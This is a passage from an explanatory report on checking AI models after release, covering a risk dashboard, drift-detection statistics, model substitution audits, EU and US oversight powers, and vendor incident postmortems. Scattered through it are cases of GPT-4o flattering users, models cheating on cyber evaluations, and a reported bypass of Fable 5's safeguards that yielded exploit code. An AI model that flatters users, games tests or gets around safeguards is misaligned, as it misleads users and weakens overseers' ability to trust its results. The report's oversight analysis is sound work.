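A newer project, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, uses benchmarks chosen for the Code's four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how the index tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each item appears in its original form, in several reworded or reframed versions, and in a realistic work scenario with instructions and documents. The original version doesn't count towards the score, because a model may have seen it in training.

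The dashboard grades companies from A+ to F−. In the published overview, Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI a B, Google a C, Meta a D+ and Mistral an F+. These grades appear to come from the "worst-case" setting, which takes the lowest score a model gets on any version of an item. Users can switch to an average, which raises the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

Some of that gap comes simply from taking the lowest of several results. A model that fails each of five versions 10% of the time, independently, scores 90% on average but only 59% in the worst case (0.9^5). But worst-case scores can also reflect real differences between models. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. Llama's safe behaviour seems to depend more on the wording of the request.

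Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight on capability, the index calculates

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

When *w* is 0, capability has no effect, so a good grade for cyber offence mainly means that the model behaved safely in the tests, not that it would be bad at hacking. When *w* is 0.5, a more capable model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60 scores 60, while a less capable one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 scores 69. The less capable model ranks as safer, although it behaved less safely. A regulator would learn more from seeing *s* and *c* separately, for the same reason that FAR.AI wants results with and without safeguards.

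Rewording a test can also change what it measures. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered items preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues say the index is not meant to certify models or companies as safe or compliant, but some users may not realise this. Of 21 surveyed people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

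## Monitoring a model after release

A Model Report describes a model as it stands on release day. Afterwards the provider may retrain the model or move it to other hardware, users find better ways to use it, and some people may come to harm. Monitoring covers four jobs that are easy to confuse:

- noticing that the model behind an interface has changed without an announcement
- checking a planned update for regressions, meaning things the new version does worse than the old one
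- re-testing an unchanged model when elicitation improves
- following up incidents in which a model contributed to harm

To detect a change in a model, an evaluator keeps the questions, prompts, tools and grader the same, so that only a change in the model can change the score. To find out whether a model can do more than people thought, the evaluator keeps the model the same and changes the prompts, tools or computing power. An evaluator who changes the model and the test setup at once won't know which one raised the score.

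### A fixed test set as an alarm

Suppose the hiring firm runs a set of questions through its supplier's API when it signs the contract, and the model passes 90% of them. The firm wants to know if the pass rate ever drops to 85%. Both runs are subject to chance, so the number of questions needed in each is about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. If the firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, *z*₁ is 1.96. If it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (statisticians call this 80% power), *z*₂ is 0.84. The result is

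*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

With 100 questions, the firm would detect the fall only about 19% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take nearly 15,000 questions.

The formula assumes that each run uses new, independent questions. Reusing the same questions requires fewer of them because only those whose result changes matter, as in a comparison of two models' individual answers. If 8% of the questions go from pass to fail and 3% go from fail to pass, the net fall is still 5 points, but about 340 questions are enough. If 6% go from pass to fail and 1% go from fail to pass, about 220 are enough.

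Frequent testing causes false alarms. A firm that tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level should expect 2.6 false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one if the comparisons are independent. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%, it would have to run each test at about the 0.1% level, which raises the number of questions needed per test from 680 to about 1,500. Following up a first alarm with a second, larger test usually requires fewer questions overall. The firm should also measure the starting point more than once, because if the model scored too high by chance on the first run, every later comparison with that run will be more likely to produce an alarm.

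This arithmetic gives the size of a test, but not how large a drop should cause concern or how often to test. In March 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants. The participants asked for guidance on baselines, thresholds, how often to test and what should trigger a new evaluation. The document lists these as gaps and open questions and doesn't recommend any numbers, so for now companies have to choose and defend their own.

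### Noticing a hidden change

A customer who pays for a named model through an API usually gets only text back. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine "model substitution", in which a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises. The provider might use a smaller model or a quantized version to save money, or switch models when traffic is heavy.

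Some substitutions are very hard to detect from the text a model produces. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. The models named their family or developer, but when asked about their size or quantization, they almost always answered wrongly or refused to answer. A hidden instruction could often make them name another company.

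A fixed test set is also a weak check on a dishonest provider, who can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The hiring firm's alarm would work better with private questions that look like its ordinary traffic, though reusing them gives the provider more chances to spot them. A provider can also use the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect.

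Detection is harder still because honest providers run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit designed for this problem. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely that model would be to give each of the provider's answers. Different settings tend to shift these values together, so the auditor adjusts one parameter to cancel the shift, then counts the answers that are still highly unusual. The provider fails if the count exceeds a threshold set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

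With 200 requests, the audit wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints (addresses that serve a model) at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers then simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers with those of a substitute model. Across 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, the median detection rate was 99%. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the audit caught none of the cases with longer answers, even with 400 requests.

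If one provider in 20 cheats, and the audit catches 99% of cheats but wrongly flags 6.9% of honest providers, more than half of the providers it flags will be honest. The audit also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

For closed models, the evidence is weaker but points to a bigger problem. "Shadow APIs" are unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to selected prompts with those of known models. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The low score shows that customers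 weren't getting the official service's performance, but it doesn't show why. The paper treats even a fingerprint match with another model as support for substitution, not proof, and draws no conclusion about the sellers' intent.

Other methods test only whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour.

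The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months, making about 375,000 hourly checks in total. Testing at the 5% significance level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. They therefore reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

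Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words, so even a tiny change in the model can change which one it picks. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

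A very sensitive check will also flag changes that make no practical difference. The hiring firm could sensibly use a cheap hourly check to decide when to run its 340 questions, and use the answers to decide whether to call the supplier.

### GPT-4o and the missing test

A provider checking its own update can ask both the old and new versions as many questions as it likes. OpenAI could do this in April 2025 and still released a bad update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

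OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Results looked good on question sets covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because users had reacted positively.

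More questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none of them would have tested for sycophancy. The A/B test had a different weakness, because it judged the update partly by the same kind of user ratings that the update had added to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that adding these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more agreeable. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and a test based on their ratings will score the more flattering model higher.

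OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Wider use exposed within two days what the formal tests had missed, but only after the update had reached everyone. Before the release, expert testers had come closest to catching the problem. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing even when quantitative results are good.

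### Claude and faults outside the weights

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 because of three faults in the software and servers that run it, not because of an update to the model.

| Fault | What went wrong | When Anthropic acted |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, from August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix on September 4, reaching other platforms later |
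| Corrupted output, from August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed on September 2 |
| Word selection, from late August | A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Reversed between September 4 and 12 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those answers had failed, a 90% pass rate would have dropped only to 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes about 28,000 independent questions. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If the misrouted answers passed half as often as normal, about 350 questions would have been enough to detect the fault in that hour.

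That calculation applies only if the test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests. A test of the same weights on a correctly configured server would not detect the fault. Routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next would probably go there too. A test run from a single session could therefore produce no failures or a great many, and its 350 questions would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

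Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations didn't detect the decline. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still pass a task. Users began complaining in early August, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. When reports jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The reports eventually prompted the investigation, and specific examples helped isolate the faults, but engineers still had to find the causes. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

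Complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, led to another investigation in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. One lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. Internal tests had detected a slight loss of intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed. It reversed the change after users objected. Another change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

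The remaining change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 87% takes nearly 1,800 independent questions, so an evaluation with few questions could easily miss it. The broader evaluations could have found the problem earlier, and Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of them for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

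User reports are good for finding problems nobody thought to test for, but they're a poor measure of how common those problems are. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that most people ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only unhappy people answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite research on the need to compare results from before and after release. For both companies, the most useful result of the complaints was probably a new test that would catch the same fault next time.

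### When the Code of Practice requires new tests

The EU's Code of Practice includes commitments to do parts of this work for models with systemic risk. According to Samwald and colleagues, Measure 1.2 requires companies to run lighter tests at "trigger points" that the companies define and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger might be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training, wider access for users, new tools or more computing power per answer. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for rigour and elicitation. If the results are worrying, the company must broaden its assessment or repeat the full process.

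The company with the coding agent might run 400 automated hacking tasks every month, and again whenever it connects the agent to a new tool. This is a reasonable way to detect sudden jumps in ability, but much less suitable for showing that a model still lacks an ability.

Under Measure 3.5, companies gather information on what a model in use can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has, for example by watching malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside them. That duty would cover Claude Code as well as the API, but only for systemic risks, not for every decline in quality. The hiring tool belongs to another firm, so the model's provider has no equivalent duty to monitor the model inside it.

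The same measure requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The measure, written by Samwald and colleagues, forbids companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally doesn't let them delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Companies don't have to provide this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

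Measure 7.6 determines when the company must update its Model Report. It applies when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The examples are:

- a condition that the company itself named in advance as undermining its case has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
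- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments cast doubt on the old tests, or evaluation methods have improved materially

If the company triggers the update by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

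The exception for unchanged models looks like a mistake, because the same weights can do much more with better software, as GPT-4 Turbo did with Naptime. The last example in the list partly corrects this, because better evaluation methods can require an update even when the model hasn't changed. A company should keep the old version and run it with both the old and new setups. If the score rises only with the new setup, the earlier test underestimated the model, and the company should ask whether its other models have the same hidden ability. If the model's weights are public, the discovery can only serve as a warning, because the company can't take the model back.

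The "materially undermined" threshold leaves a lot to the company's judgement. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. The Code didn't exist then, but a company with the same expectation today might decide that a similar update doesn't require a new report.

### Following up incidents

An incident investigation starts with the harm and works back to the model. Under the Code, Samwald and colleagues give companies deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

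| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if its model's role was indirect or is only reasonably suspected. The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that looks less will report later. To limit this, the Code requires companies to search police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream firms how to report problems. Firms that provide high-risk products, such as the hiring tool, have their own monitoring duties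 under Article 72 of the AI Act.

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must also include a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and which safeguards failed. Companies can't reconstruct this afterwards without records, and the Code calls for them to have a system in place before an incident occurs.

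A good investigation of a failure should test whether it happens again with the same inputs, whether it occurs in other versions of the model, and whether it disappears when the investigators change the instructions or tools. A firm can probably fix a failure that occurs only with its own instructions, but the provider has to fix one that occurs everywhere. One incident can't show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many similar requests ended well.

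Some harm never becomes an incident that anyone could report. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. If a model update made the hiring tool score older applicants slightly lower, no rejected applicant could tell from their own letter. To detect the change, the employer or the firm that built the tool would have to compare results for many applicants from before and after the update.

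## Tests run or demanded by governments

Companies run most of the tests described so far, and under the EU's Code of Practice they also decide how the results affect a model's release. Governments now test some models themselves, and a few can order a company to give them access. A public authority may use a test result to open an investigation, hold back a model or approve it, and these decisions need very different evidence.

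| Decision | What the authority needs to know | What a model test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | There is a reason for concern | One worrying result is enough |
| Hold back or withdraw | The model adds a serious danger and its safeguards don't contain it | Proof of an ability, but the authority must also compare other models and test the safeguards |
| Approve | The remaining risk is acceptably low | A failed test lowers the estimate of the risk, rarely by enough on its own |

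A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so tests are best suited to opening investigations and worst suited to approving models. Even proof of an ability is a weaker reason to hold a model back if a dozen models on the market can already do the same thing, because withdrawing one of them achieves little.

Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A needless investigation wastes time, and a company can put a wrongly withdrawn model back on sale, but a government that wrongly approves the publication of a model's weights can't recall them. An authority can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence when it pauses a model than when it approves one, as long as the pause is short and someone reviews it.

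### How limited access weakens a negative result

Outside evaluators can use only the methods their access allows. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things a company can grant or refuse: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
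|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

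The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". The paper matches its access levels to three standards that the Code mentions. The suggestion that AL1 might be enough for a new model with low systemic risk is slightly circular, since the evaluators are there partly to find out whether the risk is low.

Evaluators are in the weakest position when they can test only the version on sale. Its filters may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. A company can help a good deal by providing a version that doesn't refuse, even if evaluators see only its outputs. Evaluators also need time to design tests for the particular model and to repeat the ones that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet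 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, compared with the Code's 20 business days.

A simple calculation shows how much access can matter. Let π be the share of similar models that have a dangerous ability, and let *s* be the share of those models in which the evaluators would find it. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model has the ability after they find nothing is

π(1 − *s*) / (π(1 − *s*) + 1 − π).

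Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability. Evaluators with little access would find it half the time, so a negative result from them lowers the chance that the model has it from 10% to 5.3%. Evaluators with more access would find it 90% of the time, so their negative result lowers the chance to 1.1%. An authority that won't approve a model with more than a 2% chance of having the ability would need evaluators who find it in at least 82% of the models that have it. If either team finds the ability, the authority can draw the same conclusion, that the model has it. Poor access therefore mostly weakens the evidence for approval, and a company that restricts access and then advertises a clean result has made that result less informative.

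More access also creates risks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, or use a version of the model without safeguards to prepare a cyber-attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, audit trails and interfaces that allow deep tests without giving evaluators the weights.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can check whether a provider is meeting its duties if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but only for models classified as having systemic risk. The article doesn't provide for a test that models must pass before going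 on the market.

The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's own tests and safeguards. If it then requests access to the model, it must state the legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission set out the details of that access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have. This reaches AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' terms. The regulation doesn't list a version of the model without trained refusals, but experts with the weights could usually remove the refusals themselves.

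Two less obvious powers may matter almost as much. The Commission can set minimum speeds and throughput. Without them, a very slow connection could keep evaluators from using the large token budgets that some cyber abilities depend on. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the Commission's tests, so that the provider can't read the questions and prepare the model for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It must consider their ties to the provider and any contracts they have had with the provider or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably sensible, because many of the most experienced people gained their experience by testing models for the companies that make them. Providers can object to an expert in writing.

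In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A test that reveals a dangerous ability would usually satisfy only the first condition. The Act doesn't forbid capable models, so the Commission would also have to argue, for example, that the provider had failed to assess or reduce the danger.

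If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings, but this does not mean it has approved the model. It can reopen the proceedings if the information was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. A unit that small would struggle to run long evaluations of every leading model, so its choice of models and its use of outside experts will matter a great deal.

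The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, as Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

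More recent public steps concern who should test models and how. In October, the Office published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a July workshop where it had presented a plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On November 27, the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office is asking experts how long such access should last, what evaluators should be allowed to publish, and on what grounds a company could redact it. These questions are rather basic for an authority that can already demand a model's weights, but it is better to settle them before a dispute arises.

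### Voluntary access in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model before the public does. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

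The order uses test results only to decide which models it covers. It doesn't specify a score at which the government should object to a release. The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping with biological weapons wouldn't be covered.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops companies from training on its questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking what it measures or how much its results depend on the choice of scorer, which had a large effect in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps that would remain even with a good benchmark: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

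### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

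The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

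The Amazon result proved that someone could get past Fable's safeguards for at least one kind of request. That was a good reason to investigate but, if Anthropic's comparison is right, a poor reason to withdraw the model, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Because the finding concerned Fable's safeguards, it also revealed little about Mythos, which already had fewer of them and a short list of users. But this account comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake, and the government may have had other evidence. Anthropic also describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, and if that is true, the safeguards matter a great deal.

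Anthropic defended itself partly by citing tests that had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Its own teams, the US government, AISI and private groups had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak is good evidence that one is hard to find, but it can't show that none exists. Anthropic wrote that people would probably find one eventually. The weeks of testing also hadn't prevented the bypass that Amazon reported.

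To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would block others. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

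Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. On the company's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Comparing a model with existing tools is the right way to decide whether to withdraw it, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to make the comparison.

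### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the think tank Center for American Progress, argues in the legal publication Lawfare that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). An earlier essay from the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step created a licence, but the steps together had the same effect. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the model a "green light" for broad release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a de facto system of involuntary approval.

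Legally, the executive order does not create a licence. A licence would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and the order disclaims any such requirement. OpenAI could have refused. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product three days after launch has a strong reason to ask first, whatever the order says. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects to doing so without a statute, public rules or court review. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process.

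If Conner is right, the government is using tests to decide whether to approve models, which is the decision tests support least well, and it is doing so without a published standard. Someone who learns that GPT-5.6 was approved can't infer that it scored below a limit or took any particular test.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to Conner, it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether participating companies can still share models with foreign governments. That last uncertainty could affect AISI, which relies on early access to American models. The benchmark and its threshold are also secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information. In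 early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information.

### State laws without a pass mark

Three American states have their own laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers,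 beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these requirements sets a score that a model must reach. Under SB 53, the developer defines the thresholds at which it would consider a model's abilities dangerous. A state official can therefore use a test result to check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether the model is safe enough, because California sets no standard for that. The Illinois audits should make it harder for companies to hide failures to follow their frameworks, but if a framework is weak, confirming that a company followed it shows very little about the model.

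### The UK institute's refusal to call a model safe

AISI has been unusually clear about what its tests can't do. In a statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It added that its tests were not comprehensive, that it was not a regulator, and that it took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release their models. It described its work as a secondary check and hoped to give early warning of dangerous abilities. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that companies couldn't manipulate the results.

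The statement is from February 2024, when the institute had about two dozen researchers, but its later findings give it little reason to change position. Every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can also make positive results misleading, so before a government holds a model back because it completed an attack, someone should read the test record and check that the model did the task rather than finding a way round it.

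AISI does publish comparisons between models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. AISI also estimated that two recent models with public weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These comparisons don't require finding the upper limit of what any model can do. If the gap stays the same, a government that sees a dangerous cyber ability appear in a closed model has roughly four to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a model with that ability.

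## How added components change what was measured

Suppose the hiring firm has picked its model and now wants to tell employers that its tool is safe. It has barely tested the tool, but the model's provider, a government institute and several benchmarks have all reported good results for the model. To get from those results to the tool, the firm needs several further premises. Two of them are about what is inside the product:

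- The product contains the model that the evaluators tested.
- Nothing the firm has added makes that model worse.

Both can be true, and the firm can check both, but neither follows from the model's score.

### Whether the tested model is the one that answers

A matching model name is weak evidence that the same model answered. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used several models to judge whether an AI agent's actions were dangerous, and recorded which model answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 by its general name, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only the record of the serving model showed the switch.

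The hiring firm can request a dated version, if the provider offers one, and log the model name returned with every answer. This would reveal a switch like Yang's unless the provider lied about the name. Even the right model can give bad answers if it runs on a faulty server, as Claude did in 2025. The firm should also list every model in the tool. If a cheap model discards half the applications before a better one reads the rest, good results for the better model don't show whether the discarded half were judged well.

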